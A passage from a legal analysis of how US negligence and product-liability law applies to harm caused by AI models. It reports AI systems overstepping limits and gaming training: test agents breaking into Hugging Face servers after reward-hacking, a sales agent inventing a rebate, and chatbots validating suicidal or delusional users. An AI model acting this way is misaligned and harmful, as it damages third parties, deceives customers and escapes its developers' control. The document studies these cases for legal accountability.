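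If the developer released the agent anyway and it broke into a company's server, the company could use those test results to show that the developer knew about the danger. That knowledge can also support punitive damages. If the developer held the agent back, a plaintiff suing a competitor could cite the decision as evidence that holding a model back is practicable. The decision would not prove that the law required the developer to wait, because a company may be more careful than it has to be.

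Under the Hand formula, such a decision can be close. Suppose engineers estimate that the agent has a 2% chance of causing a $2 billion accident. A month of further work would cut the chance to 0.5%, avoiding 1.5% of $2 billion, or $30 million, in expected harm. If waiting costs the developer $20 million, it should wait. If customers would also lose useful work worth $15 million, the total cost is $35 million and releasing the agent now is reasonable.

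However, the 2% is a guess. Rachum-Twaig argues that developers can hardly know such figures in advance, and that courts will find it just as hard to decide afterwards what developers should have known. Internal tests only partly solve this problem, because they measure how often an agent leaves its scope but not how much damage results.

### The standard of the profession

Jurors who cannot check such estimates might instead ask what competent developers normally do. Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) both propose a professional standard of care for AI developers, modeled on medicine. A doctor is generally liable only if she departs from what competent doctors customarily do, and other doctors testify about those customs.

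In an ordinary negligence case, industry custom is evidence of whether a defendant took reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage, even though tugs did not customarily carry radios, because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

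The difference could decide the case of the man with chest pain. Suppose no developer tests how its model responds to people who are afraid of hospitals. He would probably lose under the malpractice standard, but in an ordinary negligence case, a jury could find that all developers should have run that test. The malpractice standard would help him only if developers had settled on good practices and this one had ignored them.

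It would also require him to find an expert in nearly every case. Ramakrishnan warns that experts may be hard to find, because many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. They also depend on those companies for access to models. The malpractice standard suits medicine partly because many doctors, who don't all share one employer, can testify against one another, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

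### Would more care have prevented the injury?

As in a design claim, the plaintiff must also prove causation, here by showing that reasonable care would probably have prevented the injury. This is difficult when the goal rarely affects the model's behavior. For example, the model that reassures people with chest pain only when they say they are afraid of hospitals does so in one conversation in 10,000. If a developer tests *n* randomly chosen ordinary conversations, the chance that at least one reveals the behavior is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

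Suppose this developer ran no such tests, and a careful one would have run 5,000. By the formula, those tests would have had a 39% chance of finding the problem, so the man would fail to prove causation even though the developer was careless. With 10,000 tests the chance is 63%, and he could succeed if the developer would have recognized the bad reply and acted on it. He would do better to argue for different tests than for more tests. A hundred conversations with people who give reasons for avoiding doctors would probably include several who fear hospitals.

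If the careless act was the release itself, causation is much simpler, because the man could not have received the advice from an unreleased model. But he would have to prove that releasing it was unreasonable, which is much harder than proving that the developer should have run another test.

If an agent attacks a company's server, the company may not know whose model it was. Lior suggests market-share liability, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold in identical form and that caused harm years later. Because the plaintiff could not identify the maker, each company could be liable in proportion to its market share. Lior thinks this could suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and use similar methods. But courts have been reluctant to extend the rule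 to products that are not interchangeable. An unwanted goal depends on how a particular developer trained its model, so a competitor with a large market share may never have sold a model with that goal.

### Inferring carelessness from behavior

Ramakrishnan concedes that an injured person may have trouble proving a breach. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the family can probably find evidence of carelessness if they have enough time and money. But the expense may deter them from suing or force them to accept a smaller settlement.

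Ramakrishnan's remedy is a behavioral malfunction rule, which adapts res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine of product liability. If the plaintiff showed that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could infer carelessness without expert testimony. The developer could still present evidence of its care. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. The older form of res ipsa loquitur, as in *Escola*, required the defendant to have exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to separate careful developers from careless ones, and prefers the newer test of whether such accidents ordinarily result from negligence.

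He suggests several ways courts could define a malfunction. It could be behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud) if a person did it. Here he draws on *Law-Following AI* (2025), which he wrote with Cullen O'Keefe, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. It could also be behavior that violates clear expectations of safety or contradicts the developer's specific intentions.

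The last definition resembles the manufacturing claim based on a model specification, but its effect is milder. Under Geistfeld's reading of the 1998 Restatement, a developer is liable whenever its model departs from a stated safety goal. Under the malfunction rule, the same departure would let the case reach a jury, and a careful developer could still win. A developer would therefore have less reason to avoid stating safety goals.

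One objection is that plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness will stop investigating it, so the public will learn less about what developers do. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs would also still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of carelessness can increase damages.

Ramakrishnan reasons that an egregious malfunction usually means the developer either knew of a serious risk or skipped a precaution that would have revealed it. This inference is persuasive for a chatbot that often encourages suicide in ordinary conversations. It is less persuasive when the behavior depends on an unusual cue that standard tests can miss. The reply may be just as shocking, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer was careless. A judge should therefore ask how easily the behavior appears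 as well as how bad it is.

### When the loss is only money

Suppose a company that sells heat pumps online uses an AI sales agent. The developer trained the agent with a reward for completed sales, and it learned to close sales by any means. The agent tells a retired woman that a $9,000 heat pump qualifies for a $5,000 government rebate. She buys it, and by the time she discovers that the rebate does not exist, the seller has gone out of business. She sues the developer for the $5,000.

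Under current law she would probably lose, because negligence law rarely protects people against purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender that had relied on them lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and appears to predict the market. Someone who loses money by relying on the parrot's predictions cannot sue the trader, even if the trader was careless with the cage.

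The gap also affects claims for emotional harm. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court refused to let vegetarians recover for their distress after a restaurant served them meat. If a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations, the child could face the same obstacle.

Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid economic or emotional harm as far too broad. It might let users sue over their distress when a developer retires a chatbot they have grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. He instead proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it.

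He bases the duty partly on promises that developers have made to governments to guard against such behavior. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. A developer is even more closely connected to an agent's conduct because it made the agent. But *Moore* depended on warning signs about one employee, so it best supports a claim against a developer that had seen its own agent deceive people in tests.

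| What the agent does | Loss | Duty of care under current law? | Duty under the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a man with chest pain not to worry | Heart damage | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a rebate to close a sale | $5,000 | Probably not | Yes |
| Makes an honest mistake about a rebate | $5,000 | Probably not | No |
| Enters a server and copies an answer key | The cost of investigating | Probably not | Possibly, based on computer-crime law |
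| Draws a child into sexual conversations | Severe distress | Usually not | Yes |

The customer loses the same amount in both rebate cases, but only one resembles fraud. Fraud requires a person who knows a statement is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and wants the victim to rely on it. The developer had never heard of the rebate, and the agent is not a person the customer can sue.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, write that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. They warn that this could leave the use of AI free from liability wherever the law depends on intention. They recommend objective standards, which judge conduct without considering anyone's state of mind, and would apply them to the people and companies that design, offer and use AI. Under their copyright proposal, for example, a court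 would ask whether the company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to judge the developer's conduct, but he thinks an agent can have intentions in the relevant sense if it can pursue ends in service of its goals, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

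The customer would need some such test to establish the borrowed duty. Her expert could replay the sale many times to see whether the agent invents rebates mainly when customers hesitate over the price, and check whether the seller's database contained the correct information. If the false rebates appear at random, they look like mistakes, and the developer owes her nothing under the proposal. She would avoid this dispute under an objective standard, which would depend only on whether a reasonable seller would have made the statement. But that standard would also cover honest mistakes, and courts have long worried that liability for careless words that cost people money could expand without limit.

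If she establishes the duty, the rest of her case is fairly strong. An agent that lies to make a sale has malfunctioned under any of the three definitions, so the jury could infer carelessness. The developer could show that it tested the agent, but it would have to explain why simulated sales to hesitant customers did not expose the lying. Causation would also be easier to prove than in the hospital example, because customers hesitate over prices every day.

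### One rule or several?

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main basis of liability for all of these harms, though he is open to adding product liability. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that no single rule will work. They would use negligence for some AI uses and types of harm, and product liability, strict liability or new legislation for others. Like Ayres and Balkin, they think objective standards avoid much of the difficulty of explaining why a model acted as it did.

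Their approach suits cases in which the product determines the risk. A self-driving car mostly threatens people's bodies and property, and a court can compare its design with that of other cars. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, where one unwanted goal can cause several kinds of harm. A model that has learned to tell people whatever will please them might reassure a man with chest pain and mislead an investor. If product liability governed the medical advice and negligence governed the financial advice, the developer would face two standards for the same model. The developer can add a separate filter for each use, but if the fault lies in a reward that shaped the whole model, correcting that reward to meet the stricter standard would change the model's behavior in both uses.

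## Does product liability reach a model that is not a product or was never sold?

The man with chest pain can sue for negligence whether or not the law treats the model as a product. To claim a defect, he has to show that the model is a product and that the developer sold it or distributed it commercially, neither of which would normally be disputed in a case about bottled soda. Section 1 of the 1998 Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, applies to a business that "sells or distributes a defective product" and covers harm to people or property.

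Developers of almost any chatbot can argue that it is not a product, and courts disagree on the question. The lack of a sale matters for models that a developer has published for free, lost to thieves or kept inside the company.

### Products, services and ideas

Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Section 402A of the 1965 Restatement gives only examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. A model is not tangible, so a plaintiff has to argue that it is distributed and used much like tangible property, and two lines of cases make that argument harder.

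The older distinction is between products and services, which Sharkey explains courts drew to protect professionals, such as doctors, accountants and architects, from strict liability. One California court wrote that a defect in a product is "ultimately objectively measurable", while a service is human performance, which courts judge by what was reasonable at the time. By that test a model looks more like a product. No doctor considered the man's symptoms before the model told him he probably had indigestion, and an expert can send the same messages again and count the bad replies. The developer would answer that its customers pay for access to a system it runs and never receive a copy of it.

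Courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court ruled that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive content. This reasoning would allow a product liability claim over a disc that shatters, but not over the story on it. That is a problem for anyone suing over a chatbot, because a chatbot delivers words.

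### The Character.AI case

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. He became withdrawn, and in February 2024 he died by suicide moments after messaging one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product.

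In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character Technologies' app was a product for claims about flaws in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas it conveyed. The judge relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), where a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court had treated that app as a product because the complaint was about the app and not about any idea it conveyed.

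Garcia's complaint objected to both the app's content and its design. The content allegations concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge let the product claims go ahead because the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

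An unwanted learned goal is harder to classify than a missing age check. The tendency to reassure people with chest pain exists in the weights, but it shows only in the model's words. The man would say that he objects to the training that produced a whole class of replies, not to the idea that chest pain may be indigestion, which any book may print. The developer would say that one sentence hurt him. Under *Garcia*, the man's best claim would target something other than the words, such as the reward based on reviewers' scores or the lack of a filter for medical emergencies. This may be too easy, since a lawyer can turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint that the app should have blocked it. The coding agent that breaks into a server is easier to classify, because a break-in doesn't communicate an idea.

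*Garcia* is also a weak precedent. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the plaintiff's allegations are assumed to be true, and later refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defense side's view, the case then settled before the court reached the merits, leaving open whether the chatbot was a product. The order itself is more definite, since it states that the app is a product for these claims, but it is one trial judge's ruling, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

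### Disagreement about other software

Some courts have gone further than the Florida judge. Ramakrishnan cites *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), in which a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app is a product.

Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 the federal judge in charge of the nationwide litigation over young people's addiction to social media examined the platforms feature by feature and found some of the alleged defects close enough to defects in tangible property to support product liability claims. The same year, a California state judge handling similar cases ruled that the platforms are not products but allowed negligence claims. Another California judge had earlier called Facebook more like a service, because it connects its users, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. A language model has more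 in common with those algorithms than with a platform that passes on other people's messages, so even this ruling does not rule out a product liability claim against a developer.

Plaintiffs can win without showing that the system that harmed them is a product. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) notes that in March 2026 a jury found social media companies negligent in the design and operation of their platforms. But whether the system counts as a product still affects what a plaintiff has to prove. If a California court decided that the model was a service, the man with chest pain could not use the consumer-expectations test or jury instruction 1204, which makes the developer justify its design. He would have to prove that the developer was careless.

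The rulings of 2026 have not settled whether product liability covers chatbots. California has grouped a dozen suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but that title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's filings call it a "software based service", and the question was still undecided in May 2026, when The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described the cases. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let a related suit continue in April 2026, but only because it did not duplicate a state case.

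Sharkey would set aside both the tangibility test and the line between products and services. She wants courts to allow a product claim over anything that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, and she thinks the scale of AI's possible harm justifies calling it a product. Her test would spare courts some artificial distinctions, but a large risk is a reason to want a strict rule and does not show what kinds of things the rule covers. An accounting firm that ruins thousands of people with the same bad advice still sells a service. Sharkey's approach also does little about unreleased models, because she describes product liability as applying once a product reaches the market.

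### What counts as distribution

Product liability can apply even when the customer neither pays for a model nor owns it. Section 20 of the 1998 Restatement covers businesses that give products away to promote their use or some other commercial activity, so a free chatbot that attracts subscribers to a paid version probably qualifies. In *Price v. Shell Oil Co.* (1970), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to companies that lease goods, and a subscription to a model on the developer's computers resembles a lease. A developer that sells access only to other businesses can also be liable because, as Sharkey points out, the maker of a defective component can be liable for harm done by the finished product.

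The rule does not cover other ways of handling a model. All but the first row of the table follows Ramakrishnan's analysis, and the whole table assumes that a court would accept the model as a product.

| What the developer did | Commercial distribution? | Product claim? | What a negligence claim would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a chatbot to the public, paid or free | Yes, or probably | Yes | Training, testing and release |
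| Published the weights to gain business | Arguably | Arguable | Publishing without enough testing |
| Published the weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Publishing without enough testing |
| Gave a copy to an outside tester | No | No | Failing to check the tester |
| Let someone steal the weights | No | No | Poor security |
| Used the model only inside the company | No | No | Poor safeguards or supervision |

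The two rows on published weights can produce an odd result. Suppose a company gives a model away because wide use raises demand for something else it sells, and a university lab publishes one for research. Both models have learned to agree with whatever their users say, and each encourages a teenager to hurt himself. The teenagers have the same injury from the same kind of flaw, but only the one who used the company's model has a product claim. Both can sue for negligence, unless a court makes an exception to protect open release.

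Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that considers its model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted organization for outside testing. A criminal on the organization's staff then steals the copy. Nobody sold the model, but the developer may have been careless in not checking the organization first.

The same reasoning applies when a model is stolen from its developer. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognized that someone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief who might kill with it. That case fits a thief's misuse of a model's abilities better than it fits harm from a model's unwanted goal. If a stolen model attacks a stranger's server because of a tendency the thief knew nothing about, the developer can argue that its security was careless because it risked criminal misuse, not because it risked this kind of harm. The victim would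 have to show that a runaway model was also a foreseeable result of losing the weights, which might be possible if the developer's own tests had revealed the tendency.

Internal deployment is the broadest gap. Suppose a developer never sells a model but uses it to promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model confirms a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother has no product claim, even though the developer was using the model to make money. He can still rely on the ordinary duty of care because he was physically injured.

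The developer might object that it had no relationship with the brother. The defendants in *Garcia* made a similar argument about Sewell, and the judge rejected it. Under Florida law, a duty arises whenever an activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control that risk. In *Garcia* the activity was releasing the app, but the principle doesn't depend on a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can control it more easily than one that has already published the weights.

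### Stretching the word "distribute"

Courts could close these gaps by treating internal use or free publication as distribution. Ramakrishnan opposes this because product liability applies to everyone in the chain that brings a product to the public. He imagines a hobbyist who builds a free model into an app, where it gives the locations of tall buildings to users who show clear signs of being suicidal. If the original publisher is liable despite having no commercial motive, the hobbyist should be too, which seems unfair. Courts could exempt hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

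His example is persuasive for open release but much weaker for internal deployment, where there is no chain and so no hobbyist to protect. Some reasons for strict liability also apply to internal use. The developer knows far more about its model than a stranger does, and it can insure against the harm, as Justice Traynor argued about the bottler in *Escola*.

Applying product liability to models used only internally would make it hard to exclude other equipment that companies build for themselves. If a bottler built a washing machine for its own plant and the machine threw glass into the street, an injured passer-by would normally have to prove negligence, because the bottler sells soda and not washing machines. A court that applied product liability to an in-house model would need a reason to treat the model differently. Section 2 of the 1998 Restatement also requires the defect to exist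 at the time of sale, and an in-house model has no date of sale. A legislature could choose another date, such as the first day of internal use.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the damage that OpenAI's test agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An agent also took control of part of an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

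The model that did most of this was a research model that OpenAI had never sold and did not intend to release. OpenAI later found that elaborate forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to the attack. If the model had been on sale, Hugging Face could have based a design claim on these findings and proposed a different way of rewarding the model as the safer alternative. Without a sale, it has no such claim, even if training clearly produced the tendency.

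Some of the agents ran on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Even if a model has paying customers, the copies in a test are not the ones those customers use. Similarly, a carmaker's test car that hits a pedestrian has never been sold, even if cars of the same type are already in showrooms. A plaintiff could reply that copies of a model are identical, so the copies on sale have the same flaw. But section 1 requires a defect in a distributed product to have caused the harm, and these agents were running inside OpenAI with weaker safeguards than its public systems have.

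Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness for a negligence claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. OpenAI could answer that it had a good reason to reduce the safeguards, which was to find out what its models can do before deciding how to protect the public from them. The larger obstacle is that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses, and the cost of cleaning up after a break-in may count as one.

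Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, its chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court over the Hugging Face breach. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and its statute against unauthorized computer access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Neither claim depends on a product or a sale. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST is asking for a court order to stop the practices it blames, not for compensation on Hugging Face's behalf (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system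 breach incident*). LASST says that it was harmed too, because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" in a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

LASST does not have to prove a sale, but it does have to prove knowledge. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". The 2025 California statute prevents the company from escaping liability by blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST would still have to connect the break-in to what people at OpenAI knew. It points to the decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to give the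 agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Those decisions resemble the evidence in a negligence case, but LASST has to prove something closer to deliberate ignorance than to carelessness.

### Similar incidents at other developers

Business Today reports that, after the OpenAI incident, other developers including Anthropic and Google disclosed similar unauthorized access during cybersecurity evaluations.

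A company whose systems were breached in such a test would face the same obstacles as Hugging Face, because an agent under test works for its developer, not a buyer.

The case would be slightly different if an agent under test published a malicious software package in a public code library and strangers installed it, because anyone could download the package. But the package would be something the model made, not the model itself, and the developer would not have published it as part of its business, so a product claim would probably fail. Negligence would be the better claim, particularly if the package damaged the strangers' property and did not just waste their time. LASST's suit concerns only OpenAI, so it will not decide what other developers owe for their tests.

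## How do current lawsuits and statutes classify harmful AI behavior?

LASST did not claim that OpenAI's agents were defective products, but the families and users who have sued over ChatGPT's conversations do claim that the chatbot is one. They have mostly alleged defective design and missing warnings, along with negligence. American legislators have also kept the traditional categories and have concentrated on which defenses a developer may raise. European law has a single definition of defect, so whether anyone intended the behavior matters much less.

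### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

The caption of the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* lists seven claims. Four cover design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The last two, wrongful death and survival, add no new theory of fault. A wrongful death claim compensates relatives for their own loss, and a survival action lets the estate bring the claims Adam Raine could have brought.

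Adam's parents blame his death on OpenAI's decisions rather than a malfunction. They allege that ChatGPT "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed, according to Courthouse News. They also say his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*.

BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen's ChatGPT Use* lists decisions that the parents attack, including rushed safety testing and features meant to keep users engaged, such as memory of earlier conversations and human-like cues. The law firm Tyson & Mendes adds that OpenAI had already programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests automatically, such as those that would infringe copyright, and could shut down chats that crossed a danger threshold. The parents say OpenAI used neither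 ability to protect Adam, although its moderation system had flagged his messages for self-harm.

The automatic refusals may be the most useful of these allegations, because a plaintiff who needs a reasonable alternative design can point to one already working in the same product on a different subject. The flagged messages are better evidence of negligence, because they suggest that the company had the information it needed to step in. The allegation of rushed testing also concerns conduct, as Ramakrishnan argues. A user injured by the sycophantic update could offer an earlier version of the model as the safer design, but Adam's parents cannot, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released that update.

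The parents allege that ChatGPT worked as designed, which is close to the opposite of alleging that it learned a goal nobody wanted. They argue that OpenAI wanted an agreeable chatbot because agreeable chatbots hold people's attention. OpenAI's records might instead show that training on users' ratings made the model more agreeable than anyone wanted. The design claim would survive, since lack of intent is no defense to it. But the parents would have a weaker case for punitive damages, and their lawyers would have to stop saying that ChatGPT worked as designed.

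### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" and "unauthorised use", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Its terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm and tell them not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. The company also cites Adam's statements to ChatGPT that he had first thought about suicide at 11, that people he had turned to for help ignored him, and that a higher dose of his medication had made his depression worse. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

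Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A rule against asking about suicide suggests that OpenAI did foresee such questions. OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger, because a jury would have to decide what part the chatbot played in a crisis that had begun years earlier. California juries can also reduce a strict liability award by the user's share of the fault.

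OpenAI has little reason to add that the replies went against its design. That would be half of a manufacturing defect claim.

OpenAI's defense is different in the suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman or failed to recognize what he was planning. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in one of these suits that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (October 21, 2026) reported that the company had asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits. The company says that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

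If the judge accepts the last point, the strict liability claims fail and any remaining negligence claims depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. A federal trial court in the same state issued the *Garcia* ruling, but that ruling does not bind other trial judges.

### What later plaintiffs have claimed

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California in November 2025 and have added others since. This table lists the claims in *Raine* and four suits from 2026.

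| Suit | Strict liability | Negligence | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* (August 2025) | Design; warning | Design; warning | Unfair competition; wrongful death; survival |
| *Doe* (April 2026) | Design; warning | General; warning; entrustment | Unfair competition |
| *Hebert* (May 2026) | Design; warning | Design; warning | Unfair competition; intentional infliction of emotional distress |
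| *Carrier* (June 2026) | Design; warning | Design; warning | Unfair competition; wrongful death; survival |
| *Lines* (June 2026) | Design; warning | Design; warning; Business Code; undertaking | Unfair competition |

None of the five complaints lists a manufacturing defect. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same seven claims as *Raine*, so the first complaint has become something of a template.

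The other suits differ mostly in their negligence claims. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the Doe filing, begins with negligent entrustment, the claim used against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. The claim concerns the decision to let a particular person keep using the product, so proving that the model had no defects would not defeat it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds negligent undertaking, which applies to those who take on the task of protecting someone and do it badly.

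Some plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately. *Hebert* includes a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Tech Observer reports. The parents of Shamblin, a man who died in mid-2025 after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT, brought nine claims, one of them for deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. They argue that the deliberate act was OpenAI's design of the chatbot, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). This claim would be very hard to win if the chatbot's behavior came from a learned goal that the developer didn't want, because nobody there would have known that the model encouraged suicide or intended it to.

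A plaintiff could win a manufacturing defect claim without proving fault or proposing a safer design. But the *Raine* family would have to argue that ChatGPT departed from OpenAI's intended design, and they say it did what OpenAI intended. They could still try both claims, since lawyers may plead inconsistent theories. A more practical explanation for the absence of a manufacturing claim is that California law already makes the design claim attractive. Once the parents prove that the design helped cause Adam's death, OpenAI has to justify the design. A plaintiff would gain more from a manufacturing claim in a state that follows the 1998 Restatement.

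Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida shooting, comes closest to making a manufacturing-defect claim. She alleges that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was "never properly designed to recognize the threat", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The first allegation reads like a malfunction and the second like a bad design. To support a manufacturing claim with the first, her lawyers would need evidence that OpenAI meant its safeguards to catch conversations of this kind. Showing only that the conversation scored below a filter's threshold would not be enough.

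### Where the cases stand

Judge Stephen Murphy's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed *Raine* among the California suits that he placed under common management in February 2026. In August, another San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who are suing both OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

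Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that also represents Carrier and Lines, filed four more suits with partner firms on October 14 and said it expected them to join the group. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three of them. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, says the chatbot led him unprompted into conversations that convinced him death was freedom. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. In the fourth suit, James Gates says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped their case against her for lack of evidence.

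Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Adams' estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's sued in federal court. Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue. Legal Newsline quotes him as reasoning that whether the model encourages delusions in a way that led to the mother's death "is not necessarily coextensive with" whether it does so in a way that led to the son's suicide. The same tendency in a model's weights could therefore be a defect for one kind of victim but not for another, depending on what safeguards the developer could have added for each.

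As of early December 2026, no reported decision in these cases had settled whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design is defective.

### States that sue over promises

State attorneys general have mostly avoided the question of how to classify harmful AI behavior. On October 14, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively called its products safe and trustworthy when they were harmful. The states cite some models' sycophancy, dangerous medical advice, weak checks on children's ages, and agents that act against their users' intentions. Their evidence about the agents includes OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The title of Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), *How State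 AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, describes the states' approach.

In a deception claim, the state compares what a company told the public with how its product behaves, and the cause of the behavior matters little. The claim therefore resembles a manufacturing defect claim based on a model specification, except that the benchmark is an advertisement or a safety page. A milder version of Geistfeld's perfection tax also applies, because a developer that promises less gives the state fewer statements to compare with its product's behavior.

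Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, partly on product liability grounds. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include strict liability, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

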